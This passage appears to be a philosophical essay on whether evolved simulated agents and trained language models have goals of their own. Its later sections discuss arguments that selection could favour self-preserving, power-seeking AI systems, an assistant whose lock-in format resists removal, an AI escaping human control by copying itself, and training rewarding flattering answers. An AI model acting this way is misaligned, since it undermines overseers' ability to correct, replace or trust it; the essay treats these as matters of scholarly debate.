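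In the version with flashes, however, a feedforward animat might pass. One hidden element could store "small" or "large" through its connection to itself, and the motors could respond to that element together with the others. Albantakis would say that there was still no one to have the goal.

She would have a point, because a thermostat also passes. The dial stays where it is set, and turning it changes the temperature the thermostat maintains, whatever the weather. But the householder chose the setting, so an intervention can show that a stored state controls what a system pursues without showing that the goal is the system's own.

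Interventions don't remove the need for interpretation either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that tests of internal mechanisms depend on what the internal states mean. In the flashes example, the experimenter described the copied state as "catch small blocks", but "avoid large blocks" would fit the same results. The experimenter would need to add medium-sized blocks to tell the two apart, and a new set of descriptions would then fit the new results.

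Three approaches draw different conclusions about a feedforward animat that has caught every small block and avoided every large one. On a teleosemantic view, its hidden elements can represent the blocks, because selection kept those elements for guiding its movements. Albantakis holds that nothing in its brain forms an entity that could have a goal. An intervention test would probably find no separately stored goal, but might find one if the animat had evolved in a world where the food changed. Success under selection therefore does not by itself settle whether a system has goals.

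## Agents that evolved without a reward or a score

Watson and Albantakis both used a scoring rule to decide which agents to copy. In natural selection, animals leave offspring without anyone ranking them first.

Programs have evolved in roughly this way since the early 1990s. In Thomas Ray's system Tierra, self-copying programs competed for processor time and memory. Some evolved into parasites of other programs, and others into parasites of the parasites, as Zare (2026) recounts in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*. A later system, Avida, kept its programs apart and reintroduced tasks that researchers had defined in advance.

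### The ecological game

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard applied this approach to agents that have neural networks and bodies they must keep alive. They call the setting an ecological game. The usual mathematical definition of a multiplayer game includes the players, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a reward for each player. An ecological game has no reward, but adds a function that specifies which agents are alive at each step and who their parents are, so players can be born and die during the game.

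The world is a grid of up to 1024 by 1024 cells, with land of varying height and water that flows downhill. Agents need three resources:

- Water, which they lose a little of with every action.
- Energy, which they also spend with every action, and which slowly grows on loose biomass.
- Biomass, which every agent needs a fixed amount of to exist. The total in the world never changes, and an agent has to collect extra before it can have a child.

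An agent loses health quickly when it runs out of a resource it needs. Attacks and old age also reduce health, and when it reaches zero the agent dies and drops everything it was carrying. An agent with enough resources can reproduce by itself. The child receives some of the parent's resources and a copy of its network in which every weight has changed slightly at random.

At each step an agent can rest, turn, move forward, eat, attack or reproduce. Its network has roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory, so its choice depends only on what it senses at that moment and some randomness. The weights don't change during the agent's lifetime. The largest populations had more than 60,000 agents, each with its own network. Runs normally lasted 2 million steps. On one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, a run that long took about 10 hours for the largest beach world and about 14 for the largest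 ocean world.

### Trips inland

In the beach world, agents had to get water from the sea, but biomass gradually built up on land. Some populations could sense only their own bodies and the resources in their own cell. Others also had a compass.

In a typical run without a compass, on a 256 by 256 grid, all the agents that started on land had died by step 5,000. Those in the water multiplied. Occasionally one wandered ashore, could not find its way back and died there, leaving its biomass on land. By step 125,000, nearly all the biomass was out of reach and the population was close to extinction. The last agent died around step 185,000.

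A run with a compass began the same way, but around step 150,000 some agents began walking inland to eat the biomass of dead agents and returning to the sea for water. The researchers call this mining. By step 200,000 the miners had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run.

Bejjani and colleagues counted a population as mining if the loose biomass on land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran four populations of each kind at five sizes:

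| Grid | Agents at the start | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | Without compass: mined | Without compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A larger set of 192 runs on two of these grids gave similar results. Populations with a compass developed mining at about 35 times the rate of those without one, though the plausible range is 14 to 89 times. Populations on the 512 grid developed mining at about six times the rate of those on the 128 grid, and went extinct at about one twenty-fifth the rate.

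The researchers also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones, keeping the total area the same. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but much less reliably in the small ones. The researchers concluded that size changes how the ecology works. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because success in one part of a large world can spread to the rest. If mining had a 50 per cent chance of evolving independently in each of 16 regions of a large world, the chance of it evolving in at least one would be above 99.99 per cent.

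### Sight and attack

In a second experiment, set in an ocean world, all agents had a compass and could attack. Some could also see the 7 by 7 cells around them. On the 512 grid, populations that could see averaged about 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 for those that could not. Sighted agents spent 26 per cent of their steps moving and 53 per cent eating, while blind agents spent 42 per cent moving and 40 per cent eating.

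Sighted agents also attacked a third as often as blind agents but killed about twice as many agents per attack (0.75 compared with 0.38). This advantage disappeared on the 128 grid, which makes it weaker evidence of skilled hunting. An attack kills everyone in a square of nine cells, so even a badly aimed one could kill several blind agents when they gathered in dense clusters, as they sometimes did. The agents' feeding is better evidence that they used their vision. Reducing the patch to 3 by 3 cells made them behave much like blind agents, and enlarging it to 9 by 9 made little difference.

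### What removing the score changes

No one at Harvard wrote a rule that rewarded mining or decided that a trip inland was good. Agents that went inland and came back could gather more biomass and have more children, who inherited the tendency to make the trip. Watson, by contrast, decided which containers were good for his agents.

The agents also created some of the conditions that selected them. Much of the food on the beach was there because earlier agents had died there. How much an agent gained by attacking depended on how many others were nearby and what they were carrying. A fixed fitness function would not have changed with the population.

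However, the researchers designed the physics, the sensors, the actions and the ways to die, and these choices affected what evolved. Mining was less reliable when fewer cells held biomass at the start. Agents attacked less often when the researchers halved the damage from an attack, so that a single attack no longer killed. The researchers had also chosen the three resources to make survival slightly harder than with a single kind of food.

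One could therefore argue that the rules of survival are themselves a fitness function. Zare, whose own proposal faces this objection, accepts that every evolving system needs some criterion of selection, but distinguishes a teacher marking an exam from gravity acting on an object. The teacher uses marks to measure something else, such as understanding, and a pupil may find a way to get the marks without it, whereas gravity doesn't measure anything. The robots that Harvey described, which spun in circles to earn a high score, exploited a gap between the score and what the experimenter wanted. The ecological game has no such gap, because an agent that survives by some odd trick has still survived.

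This difference is real, but it depends on how researchers use their worlds. If someone adjusted the physics of a hundred worlds until the agents in one of them hunted in packs, the physics would serve the same purpose as a score. The Harvard team varied its worlds to learn which conditions lead to which behaviour, which is less like breeding agents for a chosen behaviour.

Removing the score helps most against the objection that an agent's goals are derived from the experimenter's purposes. Someone who thinks selected functions depend on what the computer copies, regardless of what the experimenter wanted, could already attribute functions to Watson's agents.

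### Whether an agent without memory can aim at something absent

Watson tested whether his agents could respond to things they could no longer sense. The Harvard networks could not do this by themselves. If a Harvard agent saw food and then turned away, its network would respond to the new view exactly as if the agent had never seen the food.

Yet miners on the beach returned to water that they could not sense from inland. A simple rule would be enough to produce this behavior. If the sea is to the south, an agent heads south when it is short of water and north when it has plenty of water but little biomass. Two agents in the same cell, facing the same way, could then go in opposite directions because only one is short of water. What an agent carries depends on where it has been, so its body partly serves as a memory.

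The Harvard results describe the behaviour of populations, so we can only guess that individual miners used this rule, but the results from other terrains fit that guess. Bejjani and colleagues point out that on an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads back to water. With a compass, all four populations mined in each of these worlds. Lakes and channels have no equally easy rule, and only two of four populations mined in the lake world and three of four in the channel world.

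If miners do follow such a rule, they inherit the direction of the sea in their weights rather than learning it. If the sea were then moved to the north, thirsty miners would still head south and die, even if they had just come from the water. On a teleosemantic view, they would be making a mistake, because the function of heading south is to reach water.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, give the similar example of a migratory bird that still flies towards a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. They describe a goal as something like a valley in a landscape, towards which behaviour tends even when disturbed. On their account, an animal need not encode the goal anywhere. A miner without memory could therefore be directed at the absent sea, though it could not return to a particular patch of food from memory.

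Barandiaran and Rama also require that failure make a difference to what a system does next. The system might adjust its action, try another way, or give up and pursue something else, but blindly repeating the same action does not count. The Harvard agents do poorly by this standard. When another agent blocks its path, an agent stays where it is and its sensory input barely changes, so it chooses among its actions with nearly the same probabilities as before. It may turn aside by chance, but it has no record that the move failed. Growing thirst might eventually send it back to the sea, which is a little like giving up.

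### Systems that make themselves

The strongest objection to the Harvard agents comes from the self-maintenance account of goals, and a better memory would not answer it. On this account, only systems that maintain themselves, such as Barandiaran and Moreno's living cell, have goals of their own, and their most basic goal is to keep maintaining themselves. The account also covers functions. It holds that the heart's function doesn't depend on how selection acted on ancestral hearts. The function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and other organs need the heart to pump in order to maintain themselves, and the heart needs them in turn.

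Barandiaran and Rama extend this account to behaviour. Using a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. An animal's habits also depend on one another, and its particular goals are its own because they help keep this network of habits going. A Harvard agent's weights never change during its life, so it cannot form or strengthen a habit.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues more broadly that no algorithm can be a real agent, even inside a robot. His main target was language models, but the argument also covers simulated creatures. He points out that nobody gave a living cell the goal of staying alive, whereas an algorithm gets its instructions and its surroundings from outside. An algorithm also spends no energy on continuing to exist, and anyone can store, erase and reload it without harming it. Jaeger uses "mimicry" to mean that an algorithm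 can reproduce what an agent does without being organised as an agent is.

The Harvard agents and Mandik's worms are closer to organisms than Watson's agents were, but food does not repair the networks that steer them. A starving Harvard agent has the same weights as a well-fed one until its health reaches zero and the program removes it, whereas a cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart without a program to remove it.

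### Whether the organisation is enough

A programmer could bring the agents closer still by making every weight fade slightly at each step and requiring the agent to spend biomass to restore it. Food would then maintain the network that the agent used to find food, so an agent that ate too little would steer worse and eat even less.

Jaeger himself gives the main reason to think this might be enough. He holds that living things differ from other things in their organisation, not in their elements. He also accepts that programs can emulate self-producing processes, citing John von Neumann's self-reproducing patterns on a grid. If agency depends on organisation, a program with the right organisation should have agency, whatever it runs on.

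Jaeger replies first with a mathematical argument, taken from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others, that any simulation of a living system must be incomplete. His second reply is that computers separate software from hardware in a way that cells do not. A cell's genes encode the enzymes that read those genes, and the enzymes work only after folding into shape in the fluid that the cell maintains. A simulated organism does not build or repair the chip it runs on. In the example of the fading weights, the chip would store a low number as easily as a high one, so nothing physical would be in danger of falling apart.

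The disagreement is then about whether a simulated agent's goals are actual goals. A simulated storm does not get anyone wet, as Searle said, but a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. If having a goal is like being wet, a machine needs a physical body that it has to maintain, whereas if it is like playing chess, the right pattern of dependence is enough.

Jaeger's emphasis on energy does not settle this, because a candle flame also needs a constant supply of energy to persist but has no goals. He distinguishes organisms from flames by their organisation, so his explanation depends mostly on organisation, although energy may also be necessary. The fact that someone can stop and restart a program does not settle it either, because a frozen human embryo uses almost no energy and can resume its development years later.

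Even if a physical body is necessary, evolution could still help produce a machine with its own goals. A robot with a controller that evolved in simulation might have to find its own power and replace its own worn parts. Jaeger believes machines that can build their own hardware are a long way off, and expects artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biological laboratory.

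### Proposals to cultivate intelligence

Some researchers hope that ecologies without stated objectives will produce advanced intelligence. Zare proposes a world of small networks that live on streams of data. The energy E of each network would change from one step to the next as follows:

E(t+1) = E(t) + αCV − βK − γ

V is the amount of data the network processes, K is the cost of its computation and γ is a fixed cost of existing. The researcher sets α, β and γ in advance. C measures how well the network predicts the data that arrive next, and how few active nodes it needs to do so:

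C = (size of input ÷ number of active nodes) × e^(−error)

A network that takes in 20 numbers, has 5 active nodes and makes an error of 0.1 has a C of about 3.6. If its error is 3, C falls to about 0.2. A network dies when its energy runs out, and one with enough energy can divide into two, with a mutation in the offspring.

Zare's networks gain energy by making compact predictions, the ability that the proposal is meant to develop into thought. Zare also restricts the constants so that a network cannot survive by deleting most of itself and predicting badly, which suggests that Zare considers some ways of surviving unwelcome. Both features make it hard to accept Zare's argument that the networks could not cheat, because the equation refers to nothing beyond their survival. The Harvard agents, by contrast, gain nothing directly from predicting.

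The proposal is still theoretical, and Zare acknowledges that selection might favour simple memorisation over complex thought. It would not satisfy Jaeger, because the networks would maintain themselves only in the sense that they had to keep processing data to survive.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, think that AI research should start with autonomy, because simple organisms looked after their own needs long before any animal could plan. They do not think engineers must recreate the conditions of natural evolution. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree and want experiments to measure it in both living and non-living systems, for example by testing whether a system generates its own goals or gets them from someone else. On this view, a machine could have some autonomy without being alive. The Harvard agents would probably score low, since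 they maintain their water and energy but have no obvious way to form a new goal during their lives.

The Harvard paper ends with the hope that ecological pressures could be a route to increasingly intelligent agents. But Aaron Walsman, who led the study, told the Kempner Institute, where he works, that it is not meant to provide a new way to engineer AI systems in the near term. He wants to find out what agents and their environments need for particular behaviours to emerge. His team is now extending its worlds across several chips, and he wonders what it would take for something like an octopus or a bird to evolve in one of them. He does not know whether that would need a huge world or only a small, well-designed one.

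## Language models: whether training and market competition count as selection

Unlike the agents that evolved in simulated worlds, a language model learns mainly by copying people, because its developers train it to predict text that people wrote. Several philosophers nevertheless argue that this training is a form of selection, and that it gives some of the model's internal states content of their own. If they are right, a machine could acquire original intentionality in one long training run rather than over thousands of generations. Selection may also act on whole AI systems, since companies copy and develop the ones that do well and drop the rest.

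### How training changes a network

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a passage of text. In pre-training, developers show the model the start of an existing passage, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjust the network's weights to make that token more probable. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the example of a model that reads the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* as far as "unhappy in its own" and learns to give "way" a higher probability. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. It is about 1.6 if the model gave "way" a probability of 20 per cent, and about 0.7 if it gave 50 per cent.

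Developers next fine-tune the model, first by training it on instructions paired with good responses. People then compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they preferred.

The method that adjusts the weights is called gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

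new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a weight of 0.30, a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.28.

Natural selection works on many individuals with random mutations, and it does not calculate anything in advance. The creatures that evolved to move towards light started as a group of four, but gradient descent would need only one. The computer would work out that a slightly higher setting gets the creature to more food and would raise the setting, without any creature reproducing or dying.

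### Whether the changes have to be random

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and B.A. Levinstein, argues that this difference does not matter to teleosemantics. Settings that reduce the error tend to persist in training, just as traits that raise fitness tend to persist in nature. On their view, both processes provide a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

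Mutations don't have to be random for selection to give a trait a function. A trait's selected function depends on why selection kept it, not on how it first arose. If radiation happened to cause only useful mutations in some species of fish, the hearts of those fish would still be for pumping blood. When a language model suggests the mutations in an evolutionary search, the changes are also directed, but the search still keeps some variants and discards others.

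A more serious difference is that gradient descent changes a weight because of the change's likely effect, before any network with the new weight has done anything. A heart, by contrast, has its function because of what earlier hearts did. A single step of gradient descent therefore looks more like an engineer calculating a value than like selection.

But training takes many steps, and a useful connection has to survive the later ones. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A connection that contributes nothing fades away, while one that helps the model predict keeps its strength, because each time it weakens, the error rises and gradient descent strengthens it again. By the end of training, a useful connection is there partly because it has been helping the model predict, which is close to Justin Garson's idea of selection without reproduction.

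The lack of a population matters less. Training changes a single network, but an animal also learns with a single brain, so anyone who rejects training on this ground would also have to reject animal learning, which Dretske and most supporters of teleosemantics accept as a source of functions.

Goldstein and Levinstein's argument is still incomplete. If training has the goal of reducing prediction errors, then the states it keeps have the function of helping to predict text, but that doesn't settle whether any of them is about cats or cities.

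### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people take them to mean. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, in which each unknown word is defined only by other unknown words. Language models work with vectors, long lists of numbers, but the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out that the same worry applies.

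They first circulated their answer in 2023. In the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they argue that an internal state can be about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. The state stands in a suitable causal relation to that thing, so that it carries information about it.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

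The first condition is easier to meet. People write about the world, so their text carries information about it, and training passes some of that information to the model. This connection to the world is indirect, but so are many of the connections between human thoughts and the things they are about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, but they can still think about it.

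For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning. If judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, training strengthens whatever internal states help the model give accurate answers. Because accuracy depends on the world, they argue, those states acquire the function of tracking the facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative case for pre-training. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that works out the situation behind a text needs less storage than one that memorises sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5, D6, C3, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. A separate program could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity alone, with an error rate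 of 1.7 per cent. When researchers changed the internal state for one disc to stand for the other player's colour, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

This is good evidence that the model uses its record of the board, but weaker evidence that the record is about anything beyond text. The list of moves completely determines the board, so the record can be wrong only if it fails to match the list. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves compare the rules of Othello to a grammar. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are a special case and expect pre-training alone to be enough only in limited domains.

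They also accept the standard verdict on Swampman, so on their view an untrained network that happened to have a trained model's weights would not represent anything. They do not claim that a model with meaningful internal states has a mind or understands what it writes.

### Word statistics and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion. It argues that language models have serious trouble meeting the selection condition. Pre-training gives them states that represent which words tend to occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects these states towards what people believe, as expressed in texts and raters' judgements.

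Suppose a rater believes that a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1934. The rater will mark "1932" as accurate, and training will strengthen the model's states that led to that answer. The reward depends on the actual year only through the rater's belief. The paper therefore concludes that the model's states are not directed at the world.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes a similar objection by comparing a language model to a frog. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, whatever anyone believes about pellets. A language model's states, however, were selected for producing suitable language, so their connection to the world comes from the people who rate its output. Cojocariu adds that a child can recognise and care about cats before learning the word "cat", whereas a language model has only the word. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes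 a milder position, holding that training can turn patterns in language into stable states that affect what the model does, but that any reference these states have is derivative because it comes from what people do in the world.

Schoolchildren learn in much the same way, but they start with beliefs about the world that a model trained only on text and ratings would lack. A pupil who learns from a teacher's marks that Canberra is the capital of Australia has a belief about Canberra, not about the teacher's opinion. The pupil has already lived in a town and travelled between places, so the new belief joins others about the world.

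Some training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as when developers reward a model for writing a program that passes a set of tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière now focus particularly on models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. These models' training combines images, language and records of movement, and it keeps some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. The conference paper's objection is much weaker against these models, because a robot that misjudges a cup's position will fail to pick it up even if every rater makes the same mistake.

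The objection may also matter less than it seems. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent about the world, and even understand it, without having states directed at it. On this view, a model could understand much of geography while representing only what people believe about places.

### What a town's latitude was selected for

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a study of Llama 2, a family of language models trained only on text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could estimate the positions of cities and landmarks from the models' internal activity, and the resulting map closely matched the real one. They also found individual neurons that reliably encoded coordinates.

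*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match of this kind is not enough for representation. Heating bills also tend to rise as one goes north from the Mediterranean, but they do not represent latitude. One would at least need to know whether the model uses the state. If researchers raise the state's value for Lisbon and the model begins to describe Lisbon as a northern city with long winter nights, then the state affects what the model writes about where places are.

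It is still unclear what the state was selected for. In most cases a town's real latitude, the latitude in print and the latitude people believe in are the same, just as the frog's prey was usually both a fly and a small, dark, moving thing. To separate them, suppose that every map and website puts one small town 50 kilometres too far north. Different kinds of training would then reward different answers:

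| Training | Latitude that earns the better score | What the state would track |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text about the town | The printed one | What texts say |
| Satisfying raters who check a map | The printed one | What people believe |
| Steering a vehicle there, with a reward for arriving | The real one | Where the town is |

A town's real position can affect which models are favoured even in pre-training, provided that people's errors about it vary. Suppose four travellers report that a town is 290, 304, 311 and 295 kilometres from the capital, and the true distance is 300. A model that has inferred the true distance will usually predict a fifth report better than a model that repeats one of the four. Tracking the world is then a good way to predict text, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. But when everyone makes the same error, pre-training favours models that reproduce it.

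According to Papineau's recipe, a state represents the condition under which the behaviour it prompts will achieve its purpose. In pre-training, the behaviour is assigning a high probability to certain words, and its purpose is to reduce prediction error. It succeeds if the passage continues with those words, whether or not they are true. So while the frog's signal represents food by this recipe, a state formed in pre-training seems to represent only how the text continues.

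Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that a state can have two functions. Its immediate function is to help predict the next token, and it may also have the ultimate function of tracking the world, which it fulfills by predicting well. This is plausible where accuracy about the world improves prediction, but it is hard to apply to the misplaced town, because the two functions conflict there and training rewards only prediction.

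The conference paper is more convincing about pre-training on ordinary text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière have a stronger case where success depends on something other than text or opinion. A model may go through several kinds of training, and the same state may survive each for a different reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's content may not correspond to any human concept. A state that seems to represent latitude might instead represent something closer to "how northern English-language writers make a place sound".

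### Meaning borrowed from a language

Whether a model's sentences mean anything is a separate question from whether its internal states do. An ant that happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has not said anything about Nero. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a language model differs from the ant, even if the model has no thoughts, because its output depends on a language that already exists.

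Grindrod draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. In this account, people who know the person a name belongs to keep the name attached to that person, and everyone else can use it by relying on them. Someone who has only overheard that "Marta Lund" won a prize can ask who Marta Lund is, and the question is about her. A language model might also use names by relying on the people who know who they belong to, without being able to attach a name to someone itself. Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion using Millikan's theory of language.

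Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, first defend the view that a model is like a photocopier or printing press. On this view, even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. They then raise the difficulty that models can make up new names for new things. Suppose someone describes a fault in her own software, and the model names it "the Tuesday bug" and keeps using the name. No earlier text attached that name to that fault. The model might have intended the name to refer to the fault, which would mean that the model had intentions. But the name might also refer to the fault only because the user accepts it and keeps using it.

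Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. They therefore reject the idea of borrowed meaning, and say we cannot simply assume that a model defers to the people who speak the language.

This dispute has limited bearing on whether language models have goals. If Grindrod is right, a model can produce "I want to keep running" as a meaningful English sentence even if nothing in the model wants anything. Human writing often describes people who want to stay alive, so a model that has learned to imitate it will sometimes produce such sentences whether or not it has that goal. Evidence of a goal has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's behavior across many situations or what training has selected its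 states to bring about.

### Whether training can produce a goal

The state that tracks latitude is more like a belief than a desire, since its function is to match the latitude rather than to bring something about.

Pre-training is poorly suited to producing desires. The training text already exists, so the model's prediction for one token has no effect on the next token, and training would not strengthen a state for making the model try to change what comes next. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the model writes a whole response, and the reward depends on what that response achieves. Training can therefore strengthen a state because it steers the model towards a program that passes its tests or an answer that a rater likes.

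It may still be hard to say what such a state aims at. If raters usually prefer accurate answers, "give accurate answers" and "give answers that raters will accept" both fit the training history. Telling them apart requires cases in which a rater prefers a flattering mistake. If training rewards the mistake, the second description fits better, and the model has acquired a goal its developers may not have wanted.

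Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for desires in language models inconclusive. They think models' behaviour in games suggests real planning, but they are unsure whether models' behaviour is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

If fine-tuning does produce goals, they are the system's own in the same limited sense as those of Watson's foragers, because they depend on what training rewarded, not on what the developers intended. But the goals would mostly serve the interests of developers and users, since the developers chose the rewards to make a useful product. A model gets no food or energy from answering a question correctly, so those who base goals on self-maintenance would say it has no stake in the answer.

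### Hendrycks on competition among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems as companies compete, and that it will favour systems that look after themselves. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his argument before criticising it. It begins with three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

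- Individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Some of these differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce.
- Offspring tend to inherit the differences that matter.

The conditions do not mention genes or living things. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet them, because there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when individuals help their relatives or can expect a favour in return, and Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances would hold for AI systems much more capable than people. He therefore expects competition to favour systems that preserve themselves and seek power. This change could happen quickly, because AI systems can be copied and revised far faster than animals breed.

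Selection could give an assistant features that function to prevent its removal, without anyone wanting this. Suppose 1,000 offices use an office assistant that is easy to replace, and another 1,000 use a rival that stores its records in a format no other program can read. Each year, 20 per cent of the offices with the replaceable assistant get rid of it, but only 5 per cent of those with the rival do. After ten years, about 107 copies of the replaceable assistant and about 599 of the rival remain, so the rival makes up 85 per cent of the total. If its makers copy the format into later versions because versions with that format keep their customers, the format has acquired the function of preventing removal, even if the assistant has no desire to stay.

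### Selection by breeders

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that these are a bare minimum. Following Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In a typical case, small variations are plentiful, offspring inherit from only a few parents, and the population changes gradually. AI development differs because companies borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent become tangled, and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, engineers can partly foresee what a change will do and choose accordingly.

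Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. People have bred animals for docility and obedience, and an AI company can likewise favour systems that do what customers ask. A gene that makes dogs docile may spread because breeders keep docile dogs. One could call the gene "selfish" because it makes many copies of itself, but that doesn't make the dog selfish. Similarly, ruthless competition between companies need not make their products ruthless. They compare AI with aviation, where manufacturers compete hard but no airline wants a plane that crashes.

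This is a good answer to the claim that selfishness follows from Lewontin's conditions alone. It is less reassuring about traits that breeders overlook. Pugs often have trouble breathing as a side effect of being bred for flat faces. Similarly, offices that choose an assistant for its price may not notice the unreadable format until they try to stop using it. A developer who selects systems for obedience in tests might get systems that are less obedient elsewhere.

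Boudry and Friederich claim only that competition doesn't clearly lead to selection for selfishness. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive would be a grave danger. They also set aside a different argument for the same fear. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if a system continues to exist and has resources, so it might protect itself even if selection had never favoured self-protection.

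### The exchange in 2026

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a warning in PNAS. The abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment, much as it did in the Harvard team's simulated worlds. According to Stuff, Müller and his colleagues accept that breeder-like control would make catastrophe less likely, but think an AI system could escape it. A language model might predict which abilities it needs to copy itself and survive, find the code for them and add it to its own.

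Both sides agree that changes to AI systems will often be directed, but they draw opposite conclusions. Boudry and Friederich see foresight as a reason to expect control. A release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, describes it as a reason to expect rapid change, because AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. The disagreement depends largely on who has the foresight, since the comparison with breeding holds if engineers direct the changes but begins to fail if the systems do. Müller and his colleagues recommend that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

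Boudry replied in May with the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which argues that such a scenario is further off than the PNAS paper suggests. He writes in *What Does AI Want?* that he also submitted a condensed version of his arguments to PNAS.

In an exchange with readers, Boudry pointed out that computer viruses and worms have spread on their own since the 1980s without taking over the internet. An escaped AI system would have to keep stealing computing power from owners who were trying to stop it. This is a fair point about the obstacles such a system would face, but old viruses are poor evidence of how selection would affect more capable software. Boudry's paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they copy themselves without a source of variation.

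One reader noted that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from animals that people bred, and still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An AI system that escaped after years of selection for docility might also remain fairly docile. Boudry welcomed the comparison. How long the docility lasted would depend on what selection favoured after the escape and how quickly the system could change.

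### Where a preference could come from

Another reader compared an AI system to a child whose parents punish her for taking cookies. She learns not to get caught, but she still wants the cookies. Boudry answered that the child wants them because natural selection gave her ancestors an appetite for calories. He argued that intelligence does not come with preferences, so a machine would have them only if someone programmed them or selection bred them.

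The reader replied that wanting something is often the best way to score well on a difficult task. A chess program can win without wanting to win, but a system that had to make an economy grow in conditions its designers had not foreseen would do best if it really aimed at growth. Rewarding such a system might therefore give it a goal, possibly a strange one that happened to score well in training.

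Boudry allows that selection can produce preferences, and the training the reader describes may count as selection, so their positions are closer than they look. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that fine-tuning gives a model's states their functions, a machine could acquire preferences through training, without any competition between companies.

Market competition would also select among AI systems. If people controlled this selection as breeders do, it would tend to keep goals that make a system useful to paying customers. Such goals could still belong to the system, just as a dairy cow's hunger is her own even though the farmer profits from it. But unlike cows, AI systems have no wild ancestors, and their goals would come from training on human text, rewards that people chose, and what customers bought.

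In an ecosystem scenario, a goal would persist because it helped the system, or copies of it, to continue, whereas a chatbot's helpfulness does not serve its own survival in this way. An AI system that earned money to rent the computers it ran on, and stopped running when the money ran out, would come closer than today's language models to having a stake in its own success, because its earning would help keep it running. It would not build or repair its own hardware, and Jaeger would probably still deny that it was an agent. If such a system could also copy itself without permission, it would be the kind of AI that both Boudry and the PNAS paper describe as dangerous.

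## The computation and energy needed to repeat natural evolution

Language models learn from human text, so it is hard to tell which of their goals came from selection and which they copied. Animals evolved without such text, so a computer that repeated natural evolution from the first nervous systems onwards might produce minds as capable as ours without any human example. Several researchers have estimated what this would require.

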